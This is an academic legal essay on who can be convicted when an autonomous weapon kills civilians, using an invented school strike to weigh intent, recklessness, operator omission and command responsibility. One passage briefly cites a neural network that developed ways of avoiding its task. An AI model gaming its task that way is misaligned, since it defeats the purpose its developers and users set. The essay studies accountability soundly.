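# Who can be convicted of a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon: mens rea, command responsibility and developer liability

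## What a war crimes conviction requires, and why autonomy makes it harder

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the rules that govern fighting in armed conflict, for which a court can punish an individual. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries only natural persons, under Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the court and defines its crimes. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in an attack that humanitarian law forbids, the ICC therefore cannot try the weapon, the state that used it or the company that built it. A prosecutor has to find a guilty human being, and lawyers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether there will always be one.

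### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. Gaeta and Bo (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on responsibility for these weapons, cite a count of at least twelve competing definitions. Most share core elements, such as those in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), a draft that states were negotiating at the United Nations in late 2025. It covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. Definitions this broad include weapons that armed forces already own, such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

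Most of the legal difficulty comes from how these weapons work. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that people first give the weapon a target profile, a general description of what it should attack. The weapon then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits the profile, so the final trigger comes from the surroundings rather than the user. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know what or whom it will hit, or exactly where and when. Machine learning can add to this uncertainty, because a system that has learned from data may respond to a new scene in a way that neither its builder nor its user foresaw.

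A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to a human, who decides whether to attack. That decision may be poor. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds. Gaeta and Bo point to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. But a court can at least ask what the person who approved a particular strike knew and wanted. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come hours before the strike and concern only whether to send the weapon out.

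### The parts of a conviction

A court has to find that a war crime took place and that the defendant is connected to it in a way the law recognises. The central crime here is that of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, in Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute. (A twin provision covers civil wars.) McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, sets out its five elements:

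1. The defendant directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were not taking a direct part in the fighting.
3. The defendant intended those civilians to be the object of the attack.
4. The attack took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it.
5. The defendant was aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

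The first, second and fourth elements belong to the actus reus, the outward conduct and circumstances that a crime requires. The third and fifth belong to the mens rea, the required state of mind. This crime does not require a death, and civilian deaths do not prove it. A soldier who shoots a farmer, honestly believing he is a fighter, has not intended to attack a civilian. Prosecutors can also charge wilful killing, which requires a death and requires that the accused was aware of the facts that gave the victim protection.

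Autonomy makes both the conduct and the state of mind harder to establish. It is debatable whether a commander who launches a weapon has "directed an attack" against a building the weapon selected later. State of mind is the more difficult element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule applies, while the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted recklessness for this crime. A conviction may therefore depend on whether foreseeing a harm and accepting it (dolus eventualis) is enough.

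The last part is a mode of liability, a legally recognised way of being guilty. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, goes through the main ones:

- Direct perpetration: the defendant carries out the crime in person.
- Perpetration through another person: the defendant uses someone else as an instrument.
- Co-perpetration: several people carry out a common plan, and each makes an essential contribution.
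- Joint criminal enterprise: people who share a criminal plan answer for the crimes that result, in the widest version even for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. The ICTY developed this doctrine, and the Rome Statute does not contain it.
- Ordering or instigating: the defendant commands or persuades someone else to commit the crime.
- Aiding and abetting: the defendant helps someone else to commit it.
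- Contributing to a group crime: the defendant knowingly assists a group of people with a common criminal purpose.
- Command responsibility: a superior fails to prevent, repress or report the crimes of subordinates.

A person can also commit a crime by omission, if the law obliged that person to step in.

### The school case

An invented case shows the kind of situation these rules must cover. It is based on Coco's scenario involving a general and a school, and adds an operator and an engineer.

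A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city where there is fighting. The general has seen reports that the weapon mistook civilians for fighters on earlier missions, but dismisses the reports under pressure to get results. An operator watching the weapon on a screen could stop it but does not. An engineer had delivered the targeting software after tests had shown this fault. The weapon classifies a school as an enemy compound and attacks it, killing dozens of children and teachers.

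If a soldier had recognised the school and fired at it anyway, the charge would be straightforward. In this case, nobody chose the school. The general wanted to hit enemy fighters, the operator took no action, and the engineer's work ended before the mission began. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands", an established term for harm to which several people each contributed a part. A prosecutor will also struggle to show that any of the three could have foreseen the strike if even specialists cannot reconstruct why the software classified the building as it did.

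### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the claim that an autonomous weapon can do what would be a war crime if a human did it, while no human meets the conditions of guilt. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can attack civilians in circumstances where a soldier who knowingly made the same attack would be guilty of a war crime.
2. A court can convict only a human being, and only one who had the state of mind that the law requires.
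3. Because the weapon selects its targets after launch, and sometimes in ways that nobody foresaw, there will be attacks of this kind in which no one who launched or supervised the weapon had that state of mind.
4. Ordering, aiding and command responsibility all presuppose a crime that some other person committed. If no one committed one, these modes reach no one.
5. Therefore some of these attacks will leave nobody to convict.

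Campaigners for a ban add a sixth step, that states should prohibit or restrict weapons with this property. This step needs its own argument, because a person can accept the first five and still reject it.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found "significant hurdles" to personal accountability under both criminal and civil law. Mako repeated the concern in March 2026, writing that programmers can argue that they could not anticipate a failure in combat, and commanders that they had no effective control over the machine.

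Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, accepts the gap but would leave criminal law alone. In one of her examples, a sea-going weapon that patrols for enemy warships sinks a cruise ship. War crimes require wilful conduct, which lawyers usually take to mean intention or recklessness, and in this example possibly nobody acted with either. Crootof thinks such accidents are inevitable if states keep fielding these weapons, but that the weapons are too useful to outlaw and may turn out more humane than soldiers. She therefore borrows from tort law, the part of domestic law that lets people claim compensation for injuries outside any contract. Modern tort law took shape when industrial machinery began to injure people whom nobody had meant to hurt. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which the state pays, and Crootof makes a case for strict liability, which requires no proof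 of fault.

Her proposal builds on existing law. Under the separate regime of state responsibility, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by those who act for it, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Bo and colleagues note that the regime's general rules do not require the official concerned to be at fault, although the particular obligation that the state broke may.

War torts would let the families of the dead schoolchildren claim compensation, but no one would be convicted. Many of those who worry about the gap think anything short of a conviction is too weak a response to an unlawful killing. The practical prospects are also doubtful because, as Crootof herself observes, states have shown little interest in building effective international tort regimes.

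In *Accountability* (2020), a chapter of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Timothy McFarland argues that there is no gap to fill. McDougall quotes the core of his reasoning from an earlier work. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to take precautions so that it strikes only lawful targets. If nobody could take enough precautions, using the weapon was itself illegal. Anyone who did take them exercised control over the weapon, and that control closes the gap. On this view, the situation in the third step of the argument cannot arise from a lawful launch.

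McDougall thinks this is too simple, and she is more convincing on this point. The law does not require soldiers to be perfect, and nobody concludes that deploying them was illegal because they make mistakes in hard cases. She sees no reason to require a 100% success rate from a machine, and no software test can cover every situation. Learning systems can also surprise their makers. She cites a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, which developed ways of avoiding the task. A weapon could pass its legal review, be deployed with sensible limits on its mission, and still do something that nobody predicted. If it then killed civilians before anyone had a realistic chance to stop it, McDougall accepts that there might be nobody to convict.

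The concession is narrow, because McDougall first sets aside all the cases with visible human wrongdoing, such as an operator who feeds in unlawful targets or a developer who programs the weapon to hunt civilians. She also sets aside the decision-maker who keeps using a weapon after it emerges that an error makes it attack indiscriminately, who she thinks would probably be guilty. Some lawyers add that the remaining cases are not new. A missile that loses its guidance and falls on a house does not make its crew war criminals, and neither does a tired soldier's mistake. The comparison is partly fair, but a court can question the soldier about whether the mistake was honest. With an autonomous weapon, the court has to look instead at the people who deployed it and what they knew about its faults.

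McDougall mainly disputes the sixth step. She argues that international criminal law generally punishes conduct that another branch of international law already prohibits, so it makes little sense to prohibit a weapon because criminal law fails to reach its users. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also ban human soldiers, since they too kill civilians in ways for which nobody can be convicted. And if states want somebody to be guilty in every case, they can amend the law. This is a good answer to anyone who argues for a ban solely because of the gap in criminal liability, but it is less help to a prosecutor, who has to work with the law as it stands.

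The school case falls outside McDougall's narrow gap, because the general had the reports and the engineer had the test results. But it is harder than her example of the known error, because her weapon attacks indiscriminately, while the general's is right most of the time and the general can say that the plan was to hit fighters. The gap argument, in its general form, does not settle whether knowing about an occasional fault amounts to a guilty mind.

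### What states have agreed

States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. In 2019 their expert group adopted a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle leaves open which people are accountable. Bo and colleagues observed in 2022 that the group had mostly debated what people must do before an attack, and had paid less attention to who is held responsible afterwards.

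The rolling text of December 2025 repeated the principle, applied it to the weapon's whole life cycle, and added that states "must ensure individual accountability", including by keeping these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It would also require states to have effective means of investigating incidents that may involve violations. The text was provisional and did not define a crime or a state of mind, so a prosecutor in the school case would still need the Rome Statute or a domestic criminal code.

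The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair told delegates that the report contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

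On 21 November 2026 the treaty's member states agreed to extend their talks for two more years. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General and many countries had wanted. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Decisions under this treaty need consensus, so any country can block a stronger text.

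The literature so far offers no case law directly on point. Coco's 2026 survey examines the international tribunals' judgments on each mode of liability, but it has to apply them to hypothetical scenarios and cites no trial over an attack by an autonomous weapon.

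## The person who launches the weapon: intent, knowledge and accepted risk

The simplest charge for the strike on the school is direct perpetration, alleging that the general attacked civilians, using the weapon much as a gunner uses a gun. The prosecutor must show that the strike was the general's own act and that the general had the state of mind the crime requires.

### Whose act is the strike?

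Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, concludes that whoever employs an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even if an algorithm picks the target and picks wrongly. The defence could argue that the weapon attacked the school, since the general never chose it, but Gaeta rejects this argument. On the traditional view, an act is something a person does, or fails to do, by an exercise of will, so software cannot act. A few theorists would count any movement of a machine as an act for the purposes of criminal law. Similarly, when a missile goes astray, its crew has still carried out an attack, and the dispute is about what the crew knew and wanted.

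The word "directing" may be an obstacle to conviction, since nobody aimed at the school. Gaeta responds that the Elements of Crimes, which ICC judges use to interpret the definitions in the Rome Statute, lists "directed an attack" and the civilian character of the object as separate elements. That separation would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at civilians". A defence lawyer could reply that "object" itself implies an aim. If Gaeta is right, a mistaken strike on a school satisfies both elements, and the case depends on the general's state of mind.

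### What Article 30 requires

Article 30's default requirement of intent and knowledge works differently for each kind of element the prosecutor has to prove.

- For conduct, the accused must mean to engage in it.
- For a consequence, the accused must mean to cause it, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- For a circumstance, the accused must be aware that it exists.

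Judges can infer all of this from the facts, without a confession. The general plainly meant to launch the weapon. The crime of attacking civilians does not require a consequence, so the difficult element is the circumstance that the people in the building were civilians.

The default applies "unless otherwise provided", so the definition of a particular crime can require more or less. For the crime of attacking civilians, the Statute uses "intentionally" and the Elements use "intended". Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that such wording may add a requirement of will to the default rule. Scholars disagree about how much it adds. Héctor Olásolo thinks it is enough that the attacker accepts hitting civilians as a necessary consequence of the main purpose. Kai Ambos thinks the attack must be aimed at harming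 them. If Ambos is right, the general is innocent of this crime because the general wanted to hit fighters, even if it was certain that the weapon would hit civilians.

### How certain the accused must be

ICC judges have read "will occur" strictly. In 2009 a pre-trial chamber considering whether to send the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial held that the accused must have been close to certain of the result, and that dolus eventualis was not enough. The trial judges in *Lubanga* (2012), the court's first conviction, also took a strict view. In 2014 the appeals chamber in the same case required that a common plan be "virtually certain" to lead to the crime.

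Later trial judgments have softened this a little in practice. Coco explains that in *Katanga* (2014) and *Ntaganda* (2019), judges accepted that an attack's indiscriminate nature can be evidence of intent to attack civilians, as long as the accused at least knew that civilians were in the area. That would help prosecute someone who launched a weapon that fires at anything that moves, but it would help much less if the weapon usually identifies targets correctly.

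The ICTY worked with a different text, Additional Protocol I. This 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and thereby cause death or serious injury. Under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence. The ICTY adopted this interpretation in *Galić*, a case about the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and again in *Strugar*, about the shelling of Dubrovnik. Gaeta adds that the tribunal seems to have required intent only for the attack itself and accepted recklessness as to whether the targets were civilians. A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina took the same approach in 2009.

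The following table sets out what the two standards would mean for the general.

| What the general thinks at launch | ICC | ICTY |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon will hit civilians, and that is the aim | Enough | Enough |
| The aim is to hit fighters, but the weapon is almost certain to hit civilians | Enough, unless the court requires an aim to harm them | Enough |
| The weapon may well hit civilians, and that is acceptable | Not enough | Enough |
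| Nothing about the risk, although a careful officer would have seen it | Not enough | Not enough |

Cox criticized the ICTY's standard in the 2021 paper *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, calling the line of cases that began with *Galić* "irreparably flawed". Cox argues partly that the authorities rely on one another. A Red Cross study of customary law (unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding) cites international case law for the rule that war crimes can be committed recklessly, but the only judgment it cites concerned the abuse of detainees in a prison camp. The judges in *Galić* relied on the Red Cross commentary. Cox, who served as a legal adviser in the US Army, also objects that states make customary law and that tribunals' judgments are only a secondary source of it.

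Cox's example is the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 civilians. Many such disasters could be war crimes if recklessness is enough, but otherwise most are accidents. Cox accepts recklessness only under specific conditions. The criticism is strongest against the claim that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. It has less force where a state has joined Additional Protocol I and made the Protocol's grave breaches crimes under domestic law, because a court there has to interpret "wilfully", and the Red Cross reading is at least a natural one.

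### Bo's case for including accepted risk

The most developed argument about the user's state of mind is Marta Bo's, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She argues that the crime of attacking civilians should cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them, but that even under that standard users would often not be convicted.

The case for the wider reading starts from the fact that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute contains a general war crime of indiscriminate attack. Humanitarian law does forbid such attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers this the rule that the use of autonomous weapons is most likely to violate. The ICTY and the ICC have dealt with the missing crime by prosecuting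 indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. That charge fits awkwardly, because someone who fires without distinguishing is usually taking a risk with civilians' lives rather than trying to hit them.

Gaeta quotes Bo's conclusion that lawyers face an "either/or situation". Either "intentionally" includes the most serious forms of risk-taking, or most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes at the ICC. Gaeta appears to accept the second option. In her reading, the ICC can punish an indiscriminate attack without an intent to hit civilians only if the attack is disproportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage, and only in international conflicts. That crime would not cover the general's conduct either. As Coco points out, the Elements require the accused to have actually judged the harm to be excessive, and the general never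 weighed the deaths of schoolchildren against any military advantage.

Bo's reading would punish conduct that deserves punishment, and the words "unless otherwise provided" leave some room for it. But an ICC chamber would probably reject the reading today, because *Bemba* and *Lubanga* weigh against it and Article 22 of the Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

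The second half of Bo's argument concerns what people can perceive when they work with machines, because a person must be aware of a risk to accept it. Autonomy changes what Bo calls the "cognitive environment" of the user, who has to act quickly on the output of a system that may be impossible to inspect. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains that after enough training, a learning system's behaviour can become effectively independent of what its designers programmed. Such a system can be reliable, rarely failing under the conditions its makers specified, and still be unpredictable in a new place. Its user may know that errors happen without realising that one is likely there.

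For this reason, Bo thinks dolus eventualis would be insufficient in most situations where humans and machines work together. The general is one of the exceptions, having had reports of this weapon making this kind of mistake. Vague knowledge that every machine sometimes fails is a weak basis for a conviction.

### A 2% error rate

How much such reports would help a prosecutor depends partly on whether the risk is calculated for one attack or for many. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon misidentifies its target in 2% of attacks and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in n attacks is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one attack, about 87% for 100 and 99.8% for 300. A general who plans 300 attacks can be almost certain that at least one will go wrong, and should expect about six errors. But the chance that the attack on the school would go wrong was only 2%.

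Whether the general's near certainty that some attacks in the series would go wrong counts as knowledge depends on what the court treats as the conduct. If each launch is a separate act, the general's knowledge fell far short of the ICC's standard. If the conduct was a single order to carry out 300 attacks, the general knew that, in the ordinary course of events, some of them would hit the wrong target. Someone who poisons one bottle in fifty and sells them all cannot plead that each buyer had a 98% chance of surviving, because a killer does not need to know who the victim will be. Treating the attacks as a single act is more plausible for autonomous weapons than for artillery, because one activation can lead to many strikes with no further human decision.

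The argument probably still fails for the crime of attacking civilians. The poisoner put the poison in the bottle, whereas the general wanted every strike to hit fighters. Knowing that some strikes will go wrong is different from intending civilians to be the object of any of them. The argument is also too broad, because it would apply to any long bombing campaign with human pilots, where somebody is nearly certain to hit the wrong building. It works better for crimes that require a consequence, such as wilful killing, although there too the accused must have been aware of the facts that gave the victims protected status. No court has ruled on the point.

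The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Gaeta cites a warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. If the software confuses walled courtyards with military compounds, the risk to a school with a walled courtyard may be far above 2%, even though the weapon almost never errs elsewhere. A prosecutor should therefore focus less on the average error rate than on whether the general knew the conditions in which the weapon fails. If the earlier mistakes all happened in crowded streets, and the general sent the weapon into another crowded street, the case for knowledge is much stronger.

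On these facts, where the weapon has made some mistakes but is usually right, the ICC would probably acquit the general of attacking civilians. A court that followed the ICTY could convict, and Coco reaches the same conclusion in his 2026 survey. Even in that court, the prosecutor would have to prove that the general recognised the danger and went ahead. A general who sincerely, if foolishly, believed the reports were wrong did not accept the risk.

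### The operator who trusts the screen

The operator's guilt depends on what they noticed. On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it, and the aircraft's two crew died. Coco asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian.

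Psychologists have studied this kind of error for decades, particularly in aviation. In one line of experiments, people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots trusted such systems too much even after learning that they could fail. People also tend to put more trust in more reliable machines, so an operator may be especially likely to miss the rare errors of a weapon that is right 98% of the time.

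In law, this trust helps the operator. Article 32 of the Rome Statute confirms that a mistake of fact, such as honestly taking the school for an enemy compound, excludes guilt if it negates the required mental element. The mistake does not have to be reasonable. Judges may doubt that an operator really held a very unreasonable belief, but the defence can point to automation bias as a credible explanation.

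The ICTY's broader standard would make little difference here, because an operator who never doubted the machine did not consciously take a risk. McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would cover an operator who realises the target is very probably civilian and avoids checking so that they can deny it later. No ICC decision has adopted the proposal, and Coco thinks intent could still be missing. A negligence standard would cover more operators, since it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider it for these weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Some early studies found less automation bias among people who were held accountable for their decisions, though the finding is disputed.

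Legal scholar Abhimanyu Jain argues that an operator who makes an honest and reasonable targeting mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians, so there is no breach on which to base a war crime. Gaeta and Bo disagree because the ban contains express exceptions and mistake is not one of them.

### Failing to stop the attack

An operator who does recognise the school and lets the attack continue has a guilty mind but may not have committed a guilty act, because the Rome Statute refers to "directing" and "launching" attacks and this operator did neither. Most national legal systems accept that a failure to act can count as committing a crime if the person had a legal duty to step in and was able to do so.

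Humanitarian law requires people to suspend an attack if they expect it to be unlawful. Bo notes that lawyers have applied this duty to those who carry out attacks as well as to those who plan them. Bo considers the duty important for holding operators responsible, but acknowledges the objection that watching a screen is not carrying out an attack.

The Rome Statute is the greater obstacle. It has no clause that treats omissions as equivalent to acts. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion means. It also seems that a person can commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result, such as a death, and the ICC's crime of attacking civilians does not. Additional Protocol I is more promising on both points. Its grave breach of attacking civilians requires death or serious injury, and Article 86 obliges states to repress grave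 breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. An operator who knowingly let the school burn would therefore be easier to convict in a national court that applies the Protocol than at the ICC.

To be guilty by omission, the operator must also have been able to stop the weapon. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that human control (the ability to supervise, intervene and halt an attack) is a precondition for such guilt in at least some foreseeable situations. If an army fields a weapon that nobody can recall, there is no basis for blaming anyone for failing to recall it. Bo therefore wants a new treaty obligation to maintain such control. This is a stronger argument for regulation than the complaint that someone might escape punishment, because states can forbid this design choice in advance. However,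 the ability to halt an attack is of limited use if the operator has only seconds to notice the mistake.

### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

In a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller argued that none of this is unique to machines, since soldiers' honest mistakes are not crimes either. He thinks an accountability gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller, because he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

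In a 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo doubts that anyone can make this comparison between human and machine errors. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A success rate measured on test data may not hold in a different city. Bo also thinks it is wrong to contrast human errors with machine errors, since a mistaken strike usually results from both. People label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software then shapes what other people see. She accepts that wars already produce many deaths for which nobody is held accountable, but sees no reason to treat that as inevitable.

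Bo is right that the numbers to support Heller's prediction do not exist, but Heller's critics also lack the numbers to show that machines will make the gap larger. A condition in Heller's own argument matters more for the school case. He excuses a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, as long as the soldier "did not suspect that it might malfunction". The general had reason to suspect a malfunction, so Heller's comparison with innocent accidents does not cover the general. However, the ICC requires near certainty, so suspicion alone would not support a conviction there.

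## The commander: can a machine count as a subordinate or an agent?

The general suspected that the weapon was faulty, but suspicion is not enough for a conviction under Article 30. Command responsibility looks more promising because it is the only mode of liability at the ICC with a standard close to negligence. A military commander can be guilty over crimes they should have known about but did not. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that prosecutors have often turned to the doctrine when they could not prove that a leader directly took part in a crime. But the doctrine covers crimes by subordinates, and here a weapon selected the school as a target.

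### What Article 28 requires

War crimes tribunals developed command responsibility after the Second World War, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's version. The prosecutor has to prove the first three of these points, and perhaps the fourth:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
2. The superior knew of the crimes, or meets a lower standard that differs for soldiers and civilians.
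3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.
4. The crimes happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

The leading definition of control comes from the ICC judges who convicted Bemba as a commander in 2016. They defined effective control as the "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. Formal rank is not decisive. The judges listed ten signs of control, including the power to give orders and secure obedience, to discipline or replace members of the force, and to send troops into battle and withdraw them. The appeals chamber acquitted Bemba in 2018 but did not change this definition.

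For military commanders, the lower standard is that they "should have known" of the crimes. An earlier chamber in the Bemba case took this to mean that commanders must actively find out what their troops are doing, regardless of what information reaches them. The ICTY applied a narrower test, under which the commander had to have information that gave warning of crimes. Civilian superiors at the ICC, such as defence ministers or company directors, are harder to convict than generals because the prosecution must prove that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

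Judges disagree about the fourth point. The trial chamber in *Bemba* thought it would be enough that the crimes would not have happened without the commander's failure. Other judges in the case required only a high probability of this, and two appeal judges thought no causal link was necessary. A failure to report a crime cannot have caused it, which is one reason to doubt that the causal requirement applies to all three duties. The dispute matters little for the general, because grounding the weapon would have saved the school.

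### The weapon as a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that the weapon can be the subordinate. The paper is about software that attacks computer networks, and its example is Stuxnet, a worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, although not during an armed conflict. Most of the reasoning would apply equally to the weapon that hit the school.

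Buchan and Tsagourias start from the fact that soldiers also make decisions of their own, within a system of orders, supervision and correction. A commander can limit an autonomous weapon to certain targets, places and times, monitor it, reprogram it or withdraw it, and these powers match several of the signs of control in *Bemba*. A weapon that does something unexpected has carried out its order after processing the information differently, rather than disobeying as a mutinous soldier does. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander can lose control, for instance when a weapon enters a closed network where the commander cannot reach it.

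They hold that commanders cannot plead that they did not understand the technology, and that a commander whose weapon has already mistaken a civilian target for a military one should have known it could happen again. A commander who assesses such information reasonably but still reaches the wrong conclusion is not guilty. That exception would probably not help the general, who dismissed the reports under pressure for results.

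Chengeta (2016), in *Accountability Gap*, had already rejected the premise that the people who use or build an autonomous weapon are its superiors. Spadaro develops the objection by pointing out that commanders also aim, limit and withdraw ordinary missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. Control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. Armies train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and an officer who delegates authority passes it to another person who can bear responsibility for its use.

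Spadaro also argues that a commander cannot punish a machine or hand it over for prosecution. Since effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that the commander lacks effective control over it. This argument is less convincing than the comparison with missiles. The *Bemba* definition joins the abilities with "or", so one is enough, and a commander who can ground a weapon can prevent its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the judges understood "repress" to include restraining, which a commander can do to a machine by repairing it or taking it out of service.

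The more independently a weapon operates, the more it resembles a soldier, but the less control its commander is likely to have. Both sides have to deal with this problem in the analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that command responsibility faces serious challenges with highly autonomous weapons, which create most of the difficulty.

### Is there a crime to answer for?

A court that accepted the weapon as a subordinate would still have to find that it had committed a crime, because Article 28 makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine might satisfy the mental element, because it can register a circumstance through its sensors and predict the consequences of its actions. But they prefer to read "crime" in Article 28 as meaning only the wrongful act (the actus reus), which would not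 require a guilty mind.

They support this reading with the case of a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may escape punishment, but a commander who should have prevented the killing does not. They add that a commander must step in before a crime is complete and does not need to know which soldier is responsible. They reason that if nobody has to identify the culprit, nobody has to prove the culprit's state of mind either.

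Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. The comparison also fails on the facts of the school case. The impaired soldier may well have meant to shoot civilians, but the closest human equivalent to the weapon is a soldier who makes an honest mistake. That soldier has not committed the crime of attacking civilians, so the commander cannot be held responsible for it. Treating the machine as aware would not change this, because its sensors never registered civilians. If the actus reus were enough, commanders would also become liable for their human soldiers' honest mistakes whenever they should have foreseen them. That would greatly change the law for all wars, including those without autonomous weapons.

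This disagreement stems from an older one about what command responsibility punishes. Buchan and Tsagourias see it as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, and they can cite the ICTY's judgment in *Halilović*. But even that judgment held a commander responsible "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates", so it still requires a crime. The *Bemba* trial judges read Article 28 as making commanders responsible for the crimes themselves.

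Coco sees some potential in the neglect-of-duty approach. If command responsibility became a separate offence, it could develop into a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including those involving AI systems. He warns that this might require significant legal development. Spadaro doubts that any such reform is necessary or useful. In her view, convicting superiors when no human subordinate has committed a crime would introduce a negligence standard that conflicts with the principle of no punishment without fault. Her objection is strong where nobody could have predicted the failure, but much weaker in the case of the general, who was at fault for ignoring the reports. A separate offence of failing to supervise a dangerous weapon, which the Rome Statute does not contain, would describe that fault more accurately than a conviction for attacking civilians.

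### If the operator is innocent, so is the superior

An alternative is to treat the human operator, rather than the weapon, as the subordinate. The command relationship is then easy to prove, but the prosecutor must still show that the operator committed a crime. Spadaro points out that if the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from forming the required intent, the operator's superior is not responsible either. The "should have known" standard lowers what the prosecutor must prove about the commander's state of mind, but not about the operator's.

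The general's guilt as a superior therefore depends on what the operator was thinking:

| What the operator did | Is the operator guilty? | Is the general guilty as a superior? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the screen and noticed nothing | No | No |
| Recognised the school but let the attack continue | Doubtful at the ICC; more likely in a national court applying Additional Protocol I | Only if the operator is guilty and the general should have known of that crime, then failed to act |
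| Knowingly set the school as the target | Yes | Yes, if the general should have known and failed to act |

The strange result is that two generals could ignore the same reports and send out the same weapon, but only the one with the more callous operator could be convicted. Even that conviction would be difficult, because reports of faulty software gave the general no reason to expect that an operator would recognise a school and let the attack go ahead. The general would be at greater legal risk after the attack. A commander who learned that the operator had knowingly allowed it, and who told nobody, would have failed in the duty to report a crime, if the court accepted that the operator's inaction was a crime.

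Earlier malfunctions can affect liability for later ones. Spadaro explains that a first failure may not be a war crime by anyone, but it puts both operator and superior on notice. To avoid responsibility, the superior may have to stand the system down until it works properly. Command responsibility still requires the operator to have had the necessary state of mind, and at the ICC knowing that the weapon sometimes errs is probably not enough. A court that accepts recklessness could convict an operator who knew of the reports, but it would hardly need command responsibility to convict the general, who took the same risk directly.

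In such a court the doctrine would be more useful against the general's superiors. Suppose the head of the army had seen the general dismiss the reports and left the general in control of the weapon. The general's reckless attack would be a crime by a human subordinate, and the head of the army could be guilty of failing to prevent it.

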